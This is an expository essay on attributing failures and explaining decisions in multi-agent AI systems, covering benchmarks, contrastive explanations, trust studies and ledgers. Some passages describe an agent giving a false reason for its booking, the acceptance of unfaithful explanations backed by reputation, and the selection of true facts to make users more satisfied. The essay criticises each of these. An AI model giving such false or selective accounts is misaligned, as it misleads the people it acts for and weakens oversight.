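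This is the "but for" test again, and it assumes that correcting some single step would have prevented the outcome. In the street example, correcting any one booking would still leave an overload, so no step qualifies. A language model required to pick a step would still name one as the cause.

Researchers published several new scores in October 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted recent models directly (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Liao, Zhai and colleagues built EMFA, which traces how errors spread through the log before it selects a step (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Jin, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to find the mistake from a language model's internal activity as that model processes the log (*ReCast*, 2026).

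| Method | Right agent, algorithm-made teams | Right step, algorithm-made teams | Right agent, hand-designed team | Right step, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| EMFA | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| ReCast | Not reported | 45% | Not reported | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8, prompted | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5, prompted | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

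Recent models with a simple prompt are about as accurate as the specialised methods. They also do much better than the older results that Liao and colleagues list, in which a model that read the whole log at once found the right step in 16% of the logs from algorithm-made teams and 5% of the others. But small differences in the table mean little. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues imply that they tested only 63 logs from algorithm-made teams and 28 others, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column comes from a single log.

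The best of these methods usually find the right agent, but they miss the right step about half the time with the first kind of log and more often with the second. The hand-designed team's logs run to as many as 130 steps, so a person who knows only which agent was responsible can still have many steps to check.

Scores on other benchmarks can be much higher. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. ReCast found the right step in 91% of its test logs after training on other logs from the same benchmark. Without such training, GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 64% when it went through the logs step by step.

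High scores of this kind may not carry over to real failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined another benchmark with inserted errors, ALFAgent, whose logs contain no reasoning after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the benchmark beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but their accuracy fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. *Who&When Pro* may not have this flaw, but a model's score on it would be more convincing if the model also did well on failures that occurred naturally.

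The same doubt applies to a more surprising result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small language models. The classifier for Qwen 7B found the right step in 48% of the logs from teams generated by an algorithm, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. They conclude that the model contains information about the mistake that it fails to output. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, so it could instead have picked up superficial clues to where the mistakes tend to be.

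### When experts disagree

A benchmark with one right answer per log also assumes that experts would agree on that answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often for good reasons. In one example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early step, while another accepts the agents' decision to start by writing code and blames a later step.

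The experts disagree because they compare what happened with different alternatives, which is also why the street has several sets of Shapley values. To help developers start with the mistakes everyone recognises, In and colleagues suggest ranking steps by how many experts mark them. They also found that language models, when asked several times, gave a range of answers that matched the experts' different views quite well. Some of the low scores on Who&When may therefore come from reasonable answers that differ from the official one.

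Agreement would still not prove that a step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can reliably tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. Even in EMFA's final check, called "counterfactual verification", a language model judges whether a correction would have worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to return the agent to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

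Their own experiment shows how such a rerun can go wrong. They saved a program at 24 points and restarted it from each one without changing anything. The program's tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. Reruns from the same point all behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in the 5% version and at 20 in the 20% version. This happened because the saved copies did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every rerun matched the original.

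An investigator should repeat the original run unchanged before testing any explanation. Suppose the street's agents chose their slots at random and an overload occurred. If the investigator withheld one agent's booking and reran the night with new random numbers, the overload would probably disappear, but only because the other agents had made different choices.

### A causal share is not blame

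If one of the agents that moved to slot 4 had known about the eight-car limit and ignored it, its share of the overload would still be the same as each of the other seventeen agents' shares, because a Shapley value depends on what an action added and not on what anyone knew. Most people would blame that agent's operator or maker more than those of the other agents. They would also want to know whether the agent had a reasonable alternative and whether it had any duty to protect the transformer.

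Shapley values also divide the outcome only among the participants that the investigator lists. So far, the list has included the agents but not the grid company, whose published slot counts made the overload possible. If the investigator adds the decision to publish those counts to the eighteen moves, the grid company's share is 4.1 cars, and each move's share falls from 0.67 to 0.44. Adding the software company's choice of rule would reduce these shares further. The night's events are the same in each calculation, so a company could make its own part look smaller just by changing the list.

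The choice of alternative can also introduce a judgement about blame. Comparing each booking with the car's day 0 slot gives the two cars already in slot 4 a share of zero, as if they had a right to be there. Similarly, when the safe actions are the alternative in the simulated economy, an agent that works and consumes at a rate of 80% counts as having done nothing to cause a crisis. These standards may be sensible, but they are assumptions built into the calculation.

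If the transformer burns out, the residents will want to know who should pay for a new one. The answer may depend on whether the software company ever tested its rule on a street full of cars, and whether the grid company had told anyone about the limit. The booking record does not show either, so the investigator would have to look in contracts and emails.

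## Explaining one agent's part to the person it acts for

A driver whose car charged in slot 4 on day 1 will probably ask, "Why did my agent book slot 4?" rather than ask for a Shapley value. A useful answer covers the agent's goal, the information it had, the constraint it worked under, and why it rejected the obvious alternative.

Suppose the car had charged in slot 1 the night before. A bad explanation would be: "Your agent analysed local demand and selected the optimal slot for your needs." The company could send that message after any booking, so the driver learns nothing from it. The message is also wrong, because slot 4 turned out to be the most expensive.

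A good explanation would be: "Your agent tries to charge your car as cheaply as possible. Its figures from the night before showed eight cars in slot 1 and two in slot 4. It had to book without knowing what the other agents would do. It chose slot 4 over slot 1 because a slot with fewer cars costs less."

All of this is true, but a driver who has seen the bill will want to know why the cheap slot became the expensive one. "It was cheapest yesterday" does not explain that, because the agent would have had the same reason without an overload. If this agent had been the only one to move, slot 4 would have held three cars and the transformer would have stayed within its limit.

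One sentence about the whole system fixes the explanation: "The other nineteen agents had the same figures and followed the same rule, so all twenty cars charged in slot 4, which overloaded the transformer and raised the price." The software company or the grid company has to add it, because the agent's records don't cover the other agents.

### Finding the comparison the driver has in mind

"Why slot 4?" usually means "Why slot 4 instead of another slot?" *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how to answer such questions for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions. A full explanation lists the agent's goals, the conditions that made its action possible, and the preferences it used to choose between the available options. To explain why the agent did X instead of F, the method keeps only what distinguishes the two. It drops the goals that X and F share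 and the conditions for earlier steps, which the user has not questioned.

In Winikoff's example, the coffee-fetching agent described earlier this time picks up its own staff card on the way to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six facts, including that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks the contrastive question, why it didn't get a colleague's card instead, the answer contains only two: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own. In a test on 1,000 random plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten facts.

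An explanation that compares slot 4 with slot 1 gives the driver only the two car counts and the agent's preference for emptier slots. It omits the goal of charging the car because either slot would have achieved it. If the driver names no alternative, the method keeps every fact that matters for at least one possible alternative, so the explanation would compare slot 4 with all three other slots.

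Guessing the wrong alternative can leave the person's question unanswered. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compares this with tossing the pancake in the air. It therefore leaves out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may be why people preferred the full explanation. A driver who asks "Why slot 4?" may mean "instead of a slot with room for my car", and the answer then has to include the other nineteen agents.

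The explanation should also make clear whether the agent chose an option or had no alternative. Suppose a driver gets home late and only slot 4 starts after they arrive. The agent would book slot 4 at any price, so "It was cheapest yesterday" could be true without being the reason. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) is working on this problem for agents with several goals. An agent may be likely to achieve a goal because its actions favour that goal or because circumstances make it easy. Montese proposes comparing that likelihood with the highest the agent could reach if it pursued only that goal. The aim is to produce explanations such as that a self-driving car had planned both to change lanes and to stay safe, then put safety first when another vehicle appeared.

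### When the decision involves other people

The sentence about the other nineteen agents adds information about other households to one driver's explanation. Kraus and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when a decision is joint, and call the problem xMASE, short for "explainable decisions in multi-agent environments". Everyone wants a program that classifies photographs to be accurate, but passengers being assigned to taxis want different things, so none of them can tell what the program was trying to achieve without learning something about the others' preferences. They may also want to know whether the result was fair, or may envy someone who got a better deal.

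In the paper's main example, Bob shares a taxi with Alice. His ride takes 30 minutes and costs $25, and the taxi drops Alice off first. The system could give Bob several reasons for this arrangement, some of which reveal more about Alice than others.

| Possible explanation for Bob | What it reveals about Alice |
|---|---|
| Sharing saves you $10 | Nothing |
| Alice's stop is on your route and adds only five minutes | Little that Bob won't see from the taxi |
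| Dropping you first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip | Little that Bob won't see from the taxi |
| Alice is paying $30 | Her fare |
| Alice teaches at 8 a.m. and would be late | Her job and part of her schedule |

The last reason may persuade Bob best, but it reveals details of Alice's working life to a stranger. The first reason protects her privacy completely but does not explain why she gets out before him.

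Leaving out the other person's name may not be enough to keep their constraints private. In a second example, Bob and Alice each have to teach for four hours in the same classroom. Bob can work only between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., and Alice only between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. The timetable gives Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4, although Bob would rather finish by 3. If each of them teaches in one unbroken block, this is the only timetable that works, and the system could tell Bob just that. But he knows who else uses the room, so he can work out that Alice is unavailable later in the day.

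Kraus and colleagues propose that the system generate several true explanations, then use a model trained on people's reactions to pick the one most likely to satisfy the particular user. This could help when the decision is fair. But the explanation that most satisfies a user may not be the one that helps them judge the decision, especially if the decision was unfair.

Their proposal also assumes that one system weighs everyone's preferences. That would suit a street where the grid company assigned the slots. On the original street, nobody weighed the drivers' preferences against each other, so telling a driver that "we balanced your needs with your neighbours' needs" would be false.

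### How AXIS questions a simulator

The agent's log shows what it did, but not how the other agents would have reacted if it had acted differently. AXIS, a system that first appeared in a 2025 preprint, simulates those reactions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model queries a simulator and writes an explanation based on the results.

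AXIS draws on a theory that when people select a cause for an event, they prefer a factor that correlates with it across many similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking, because drunk drivers crash in many similar situations, whether or not that tree is there.

The language model can make four kinds of request:

- **Add:** put another agent into the scene, with a given starting point and goal.
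- **Remove:** take one agent out from the start.
- **What if:** make one agent act differently from a given moment.
- **What:** report what one agent was doing at a given moment.

A user might ask, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" AXIS converts the record of the scene into text and gives it to the language model with the question. The model chooses a request, the simulator runs it, and AXIS converts the result back into text, including how well vehicle 0 did on its own measures, such as speed and safety. The model then drafts an explanation and chooses its next request. This repeats until the model indicates that it has enough information or reaches the limit of ten rounds, and the model then writes the final explanation. It took about five rounds on average.

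In this scene, another car had cut in front of vehicle 0 and was slowing to turn right. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that the other car had moved ahead and created space. With the simulator, the model explained that vehicle 0 had changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. In place of human readers, another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation for preference and for how well it matched an expert's. It then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell in the table gives the result without the simulator, then with it.

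| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (1–5) | Preference (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
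| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation at all, Claude predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time.

Correctness improved for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. These gains are less certain than they look. The percentages imply only 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59% to 73% comes from three more correct predictions. AXIS also drafted an explanation in every round, and the table uses the draft that Claude rated highest, whereas the models without a simulator had one attempt. A real user would have no judge to pick the best draft.

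Predictions of the next action got worse for three models. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge. Claude also marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances that people might not want. The researchers recommend a comparison with human readers.

AXIS had trouble with the two scenarios in which a driver behaved irrationally and the three in which a vehicle was hidden from view. The language models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never tested what would happen if one was not.

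AXIS could simulate what would have happened if our driver's agent had stayed in slot 1, and tell the driver that the car would have charged there alone at a much lower price. But each request to the simulator changes only one agent, and the overload would still happen after any such change. To test the common cause, AXIS would need a new kind of request, such as one that withholds the slot counts from every agent.

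### Whether explanations build trust

Companies often hope that explaining a system will make people trust it, and in some experiments it does. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested a system that searches for good settings for a task, with 213 participants. Explanations increased trust whether they used pictures, rules or ordinary language, with no significant difference between formats. However, participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not increase as consistently, which suggests that people can come to trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better.

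An explanation may also help restore trust after something has gone wrong. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust fell after a robot refused a request. Trust later averaged 7.89, close to its original level, among the 19 people who had received an explanation, and 6.21 among the 19 who had not.

Letting people explore alternatives might help too. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants who could interact with counterfactual explanations reported more trust and understanding than those who received fixed ones. The study relied on self-reported trust, so it does not show that participants used the system more wisely.

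Other experiments found no benefit from explanations. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared programs that make plans and found that explanations did not increase trust after controlling for whether the plans were correct, though correctness did seem to affect trust. A driver may likewise care more about the bill than about the reasons for it.

Explanations can reduce people's confidence in a system. Winikoff showed people six situations involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and gave one group full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people given the full explanation were less likely than people given none to believe the system had done the right thing.

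Median trust was higher with the contrastive explanations than with the full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The results come from 104 people, excluding 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust. Trust in the robot was also moderately correlated with trust in technology in general, and trust in the drone somewhat less so.

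Winikoff also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Whether that is bad depends on the recommendations. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Winikoff describes the robot and the drone as trustworthy, so losing confidence in them was a mistake. The charging agent puts its car in the most crowded slot every night from day 1 to day 4, so a driver is right to lose confidence in it, and an explanation that increased the driver's trust would be harmful.

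All of these experiments concern a single system, not a decentralised group. The closest multi-agent evidence comes from the two studies of robot teams by Boggess, Kraus and Feng described earlier, but their results on trust were mixed, and they compared one kind of explanation with another rather than with no explanation. The claim that explaining a collective decision builds trust therefore has little direct support.

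### Complicated rules and private reasons

Explanations may help people act well even if they do not increase trust. *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, concludes that the complexity of a system largely determines how useful explanations are to people. The evidence comes from an experiment that Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) reported in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*.

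Thirty-five people played a game where they crossed a map shared with eight software agents. When two paths conflicted, a set of rules determined who had right of way. Each player had two, four or nine rules to apply. Collisions, detours and slow decisions used up fuel, and the player's score was the fuel left at the end. Everyone played one round with the rules alone and one with added hints, such as which rule settled a conflict and which argument it defeated.

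Players scored better with hints when the game had nine rules, but worse with them when it had two. Nine of the twelve people with the most complicated rules found the hints very useful and relied on them, while six of the eleven with the simplest rules found them of no use. The hints practically told players who had right of way, so some of the improvement may have come from following instructions instead of understanding the rules. The experiment measured performance and how challenging the game felt, but not trust.

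The street's booking rule is simple enough to explain in a sentence. A charging service with rules for medical needs, shift work, battery levels and a dozen exceptions would be more like the nine-rule game, and its users would probably benefit more from an explanation of each booking.

The thesis also studies partial information and perceived unfairness, but in simulated agents, not people. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that settle disputes by exchanging arguments. Each argument reveals private information, and each agent may reveal only a limited amount. If an agent runs out of arguments, it accepts the result. If it still has a good argument but using it would exceed the limit, it gives way and counts the result as unfair.

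Their example is a dispute over a priority seat on public transport. Someone with a serious health condition might give up the seat rather than describe the condition to a stranger. The same could happen on the street if two agents wanted the last place in slot 1 and one driver had a hospital appointment they preferred not to mention. Telling that driver "The other car has to leave earlier" would not convince them that they should have lost.

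The first simulation had 1,900 groups of 50 agents, with different limits and ways of choosing arguments. The best approach was to choose the argument with the fewest possible counterarguments. In a second simulation, of speedboats working out who should give way, always revealing the least sensitive fact first worked worst. Those facts tended to be weak, so the boats had to reveal more. When agents could reveal almost nothing, no approach worked well.

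Choosing arguments well can therefore reduce the conflict between privacy and fairness, but not remove it. The simulations calculate the agents' sense of unfairness and do not show whether people would feel the same way.

### What an explanation should leave out

The sentence about the other nineteen agents reveals little about any neighbour because they all did the same thing. If the cars had charged in different slots, "One other car charged in slot 3, after midnight" could tell a driver when a particular neighbour was at home. A company can often avoid revealing this by giving a total for the whole street, unless the driver's complaint is about fairness.

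A company can also mislead people with true statements. In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) took up the xMASE idea and studied how to choose explanations that increase passengers' satisfaction with a shared ride. According to the data record *Satisfaction from shared rides*, one of their experiments compared giving people all the known information, a random selection of it, and a selection made by an algorithm. The later paper *Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* gives the example of telling a passenger what a private taxi would have cost.

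That fact is accurate and useful, but an algorithm that selects facts to increase satisfaction would tend to mention the private taxi when it is expensive and leave it out when it is cheap. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* distinguishes a faithful explanation, which follows the system's actual logic, from a justification, which argues that the user should accept the decision and need not reflect that logic. Selecting among true facts can turn an explanation into a justification. One safeguard is to fix in advance which comparisons every passenger receives.

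Users can exploit explanations too. Suppose a driver learns the booking rule after day 1, when slots 1, 2 and 3 were all empty. If the system accepts false bookings, the driver can add a false booking for slot 1 to the day 1 records. Slots 2 and 3 then tie as the emptiest, so the other nineteen agents book slot 2 the next night, and the driver overrides their own agent to charge alone in slot 1. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent honest drivers from understanding their bills. Checking that a car turned up for each booking would be better, perhaps along with keeping a record of each agent's past conduct.

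Even honest people may respond to an explanation in ways that change the outcome. The traffic research by Arnott and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is usually cited to warn that informing every driver can lengthen everyone's delay. A small invented example shows how.

Twenty drivers travel to town by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every car on it, and a wide road, which always takes 21 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. With ten cars on each route, everyone takes 10 + 21 = 31 minutes.

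An app then tells all the drivers about a lane that connects the two narrow roads and takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it would need only 10 + 11 = 21 minutes. But when all twenty use it, every driver is on both narrow roads and the trip takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, because going back to a wide road would take 41 minutes. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of problem in networks where different drivers know about different roads.

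Informing everyone does not always make traffic worse. In a model of the morning rush hour by De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991), commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes whose capacities vary, and perfectly informing all of them about the capacities reduces expected travel costs. The effect of information therefore depends on what drivers learn and how they can respond to it.

Experience may matter as well. In the laboratory experiment *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving all users information about past congestion made things worse at first. After people adjusted, groups in which some or all members had the information did better than groups in which nobody had it. *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information* is even closer to the charging example, because participants chose when to depart and were given varying amounts of information about earlier departures.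 Congestion occurred at every level of information.

Unlike people, the street's agents cannot learn to stop following the crowd, because their rule never changes. Drivers can still override their agents after reading an explanation, so its wording matters. Telling them "All twenty agents chose slot 4 last night" is fairly safe, but telling all twenty households "Use slot 2 tonight" would cause another overload. If the grid company wants to give advice, it could recommend each slot to five households, though the software company would have to let the households' agents follow the recommendations.

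## Using a distributed ledger when no central party is trusted

If one software company runs all twenty agents, it can look up their bookings and easily add a sentence about the other nineteen. If the households used agents from five companies, each company would have only part of the record and might not trust the others' parts. To explain the overload, someone would have to combine the five logs and show that nobody had altered them.

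Logs can be hard to join even inside one organisation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a mortgage application that passes through four agents, which write to four databases with no links between the entries. Even if each database is accurate, nobody can follow the application from start to finish. That becomes a legal problem if the lender refuses the loan. US credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), yet in one regulated financial deployment no agent framework could supply them from its own logs.

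The mortgage lender does not need a ledger because it controls all four agents. It can give each application a number and make every agent include that number in every entry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an Australian report from August 2026, calls control by one organisation "singular governance". Under "federated governance", several organisations agree on common rules, but each can inspect only its own agents. In "open environments", agents deal with strangers, and no authority can make anyone keep a log.

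When agents from several organisations cause harm together, it may be impossible to trace responsibility from one organisation to another. The Australian report calls this a "broken attribution chain". For federated systems, it proposes a shared way to identify who is responsible for each agent, a log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each organisation on the record of its own agents' actions. Many organisations lack even the first of these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

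A joined log must also contain the right facts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum fields for eight stages, from the source data to the feedback after a decision takes effect. They include where each instruction came from, what permission each agent had and who approved the action. In one example, an agent asks for a second agent to be allowed to pay refunds of up to 5,000. The request is refused because the first agent has no payment right to pass on, and the record shows both the request and the refusal.

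### How a ledger works

A distributed ledger is a shared record, copied across many parties, to which they add entries by agreement. The best-known kind is a blockchain, which groups entries into blocks. Suppose the grid company, the software company, the energy regulator and a residents' association each keep a copy of the street's bookings. A booking would reach the ledger in four steps:

1. The agent writes an entry, such as "Household 7, slot 4, day 1", and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since.
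2. One member collects the new entries into a block and adds the hash of the previous block. A hash is a number calculated from a piece of data, and it works like a fingerprint, because changing the data changes the hash.
3. The members use an agreed procedure to decide which block comes next.
4. Every member adds that block to its own copy.

The third step depends on who may take part. Anyone can add blocks to a "permissionless" ledger, so it needs a way to stop one person from outvoting everyone else with thousands of computers. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes two common solutions. Bitcoin uses "proof of work", in which computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Ethereum uses "proof of stake", which picks the next contributor partly at random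 and partly by criteria such as how much of the ledger's currency they hold. If there are two valid blocks for the same place in the chain, members usually build on the longer chain, so an entry becomes final only after several more blocks have been added.

A "permissioned" ledger admits only members that an authority has approved. They know one another, so they can simply vote. Standard voting methods work as long as fewer than a third of the members are faulty or dishonest, so the street's four-member ledger could tolerate one such member.

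Many ledgers can also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. A smart contract could reject the ninth booking for any slot to prevent the overload, although an ordinary booking server could do the same.

### Catching a changed entry

Suppose the software company edits its copy to show five cars in each slot, to hide the overload on day 1. A simplified fingerprint shows how the other members would find out. Multiplying the previous day's fingerprint by 10 and adding the slot number (1 to 4) of each car gives a total. The new fingerprint is the remainder when that total is divided by 97.

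On day 0 there is no previous fingerprint, so the total is 8 + 12 + 12 + 8 = 40. On day 1 it is 10 × 40 + 20 × 4 = 480, which leaves a remainder of 92.

| Day | True slot counts | True fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit to day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 92 | 62 |
| 2 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 0, 20, 0, 0 | 31 | 38 |
| 4 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 39 | 12 |

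The block for day 2 contains the fingerprint for day 1, which is 92. If the company changes only the counts for day 1, anyone who recalculates that fingerprint gets 62 instead of 92. The company could make its own copy consistent by also recalculating every later fingerprint. But that copy would then end with the fingerprint 12, while the other three copies would end with 39. The members could then work backwards and trace the difference to day 1.

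Someone could easily change the record without changing this fingerprint. For example, ten cars in slot 1 and ten in slot 3 give the same result as twenty in slot 2. Real ledgers use hash functions designed to make it practically impossible to find two records with the same hash.

The signatures are a second safeguard, because the company would need the agents' private keys to sign the false bookings. However, a company that runs the agents probably holds their keys, in which case only the other members' copies protect the record.

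### A false reason is just as safe

Suppose household 7's agent adds a reason to its booking on day 1: "The driver needs the car by 6 a.m." In fact it booked slot 4 because that slot had been the least crowded. The agent signs the false reason, the members add it to a block, and all four copies match. The ledger proves that the agent gave this reason on day 1, but not that the reason is true.

The same goes for any other false input, such as a wrong slot count. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on ledgers for agents, warns that a ledger cannot verify that a language model's reasoning is correct or that the information the model retrieved is true. The Australian report also points out that a signature only commits the signer to the record and does not prove that an action happened.

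That commitment is still useful because the company cannot replace the false reason with a better one after a complaint. If other parties have also recorded the driver's settings and the slot counts on the ledger, an investigator can see that the driver never set a 6 a.m. deadline and that slot 4 had been the emptiest, which makes the false entry easier to expose.

### Using reputation when there is no time to explain

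Calvaresi, Mualla and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Systems through Blockchain Technology*, propose supporting explanations more directly by recording agents' reputations on a ledger. An agent's good reputation could then make up for a short explanation, while an agent with a poor reputation could compensate by explaining itself well.

They give the example of a drone that discovers a forest fire too large for it to handle alone. It has to persuade people at a firefighting centre to send more drones, and a detailed explanation would waste time. It could instead send a brief one, and the centre could check the drone's identity and past conduct on the ledger.

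If another drone has a record of false alarms, the centre might ignore its next report even if the fire is real. If there is time, the drone could explain the alarm and send pictures of the fire, which might also start to repair its reputation. A drone that cannot reach the ledger could support its report in the same way.

Calvaresi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four situations.

| Situation | Quality of explanation | Support from ledger | Total | Recipient's understanding | Time available |
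|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enough time, able recipient | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 2. Little time, able recipient | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3. Enough time, less able recipient, full explanation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 4. Enough time, less able recipient, reduced explanation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 seconds |

The figures are illustrative, and only the times have a unit. The total is the quality of the explanation plus the support from the ledger. The paper compares this total with the recipient's understanding and calls the result the "gain", which is 10/5 in situation 3. In situation 2, the agent has less time, so the quality of its explanation drops to 7 and the ledger supplies the other 3. In situation 4, the recipient could not follow a better explanation, so the agent does not spend effort on one.

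In these sums, a point of reputation can replace a point of explanation. Calvaresi and colleagues acknowledge that one may count for more than the other and that tests would have to determine the weights.

### The drone delivery example

The main example is a swarm of delivery drones. A drone needs a minimum reputation to join, but one that falls short can explain why the swarm should admit it anyway. The drones vote on new members and on which tasks to accept, and each can explain its preference before a vote.

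When someone in a smart home orders a delivery, they negotiate with a drone swarm, and both sides take reputation and explanations into account. If they agree, a smart contract records the package, the client, the location and the assigned drone. The drone makes a second contract with a traffic coordinator, which reserves an air corridor. At the house, a smart window checks the ledger to confirm that the drone belongs to the swarm that signed the contract. The window then opens, the drone drops the package, and the coordinator can release the corridor. If a drone misbehaves, several parties can report it on the ledger, and the drone can explain its behaviour afterwards.

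The first step in deciding whether to trust an agent is to check how much time is available. If there is too little time for an explanation, the other party rejects the agent's request unless its reputation is above a threshold. If there is enough time, the agent can rely on its reputation, an explanation or both. How much each counts depends on the context, the problem, how well the agent can explain it and how well the recipient can understand it. The law may require an explanation no matter how good the agent's reputation is.

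Calvaresi and colleagues add that a low reputation "cannot be ignored", even when the explanation is adequate. This limits their earlier claim that an explanation can make up for a bad record, but they do not say by how much. The swarm is a design, and they leave much of it to future work, including how to calculate reputations and how to stop malicious agents from adding false reports about others.

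### Whether reputation can replace reasons

Calvaresi and colleagues accept two kinds of lower-quality explanation. A coarse-grained explanation leaves out detail, while an unfaithful one does not reflect how the agent made its decision. They propose backing both with the ledger so that people's trust does not suffer, except where transparency is mandatory.

Coarse-grained explanations are reasonable in an emergency. "Large fire, one drone is not enough" is short and true, and the centre can ask for more detail later. Unfaithful explanations are much harder to defend, because a lack of time justifies saying less but doesn't justify saying something false. A good reputation makes the problem worse. If a charging agent with a good record tells its driver that slot 4 suited their schedule, the driver is more likely to believe it and less likely to find out about the shared rule that caused the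 overload.

They suggest contrastive explanations as a way to produce explanations that are unfaithful but easy to understand. But a contrastive explanation can also be faithful. Winikoff's method, for example, can produce a short explanation without inventing anything, because it selects facts from the agent's full explanation.

Reputation can sometimes replace reasons when someone only has to decide whether to act on a request. If 49 of a drone's last 50 fire reports were correct, that record is probably better evidence than a paragraph of its reasoning. The delivery window also needs no reasons, because it only checks whether this drone has permission to deliver this package.

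Reputation is much less useful to someone who wants to prevent a failure or challenge a decision, because scores for individual agents cannot explain an outcome that arises from how the agents interact. On day 0, all twenty charging agents could have had perfect reputations, since each had followed its rule and no slot was over the limit. The next day they overloaded the transformer by following the same rule.

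### What to put on the ledger

Zhu, Li and colleagues would use a ledger to record the facts that several organisations need to verify, such as identities, permissions, sources of information, commitments to do a task, changes in reputation and conditions for payment. They argue against moving all of an agent's reasoning and computation onto the ledger, so the agents would do their work elsewhere.

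*DART* (2026) shows what this division might look like. Its ledger records which agent took on which task, the task's status and time, and the agents' reputations, rewards and penalties. Reasoning steps, source code and finished work are stored separately because keeping them on the ledger would be expensive. For each of these files, the ledger holds only an identifier calculated from the file's content, so anyone who retrieves the file can check that it is the original.

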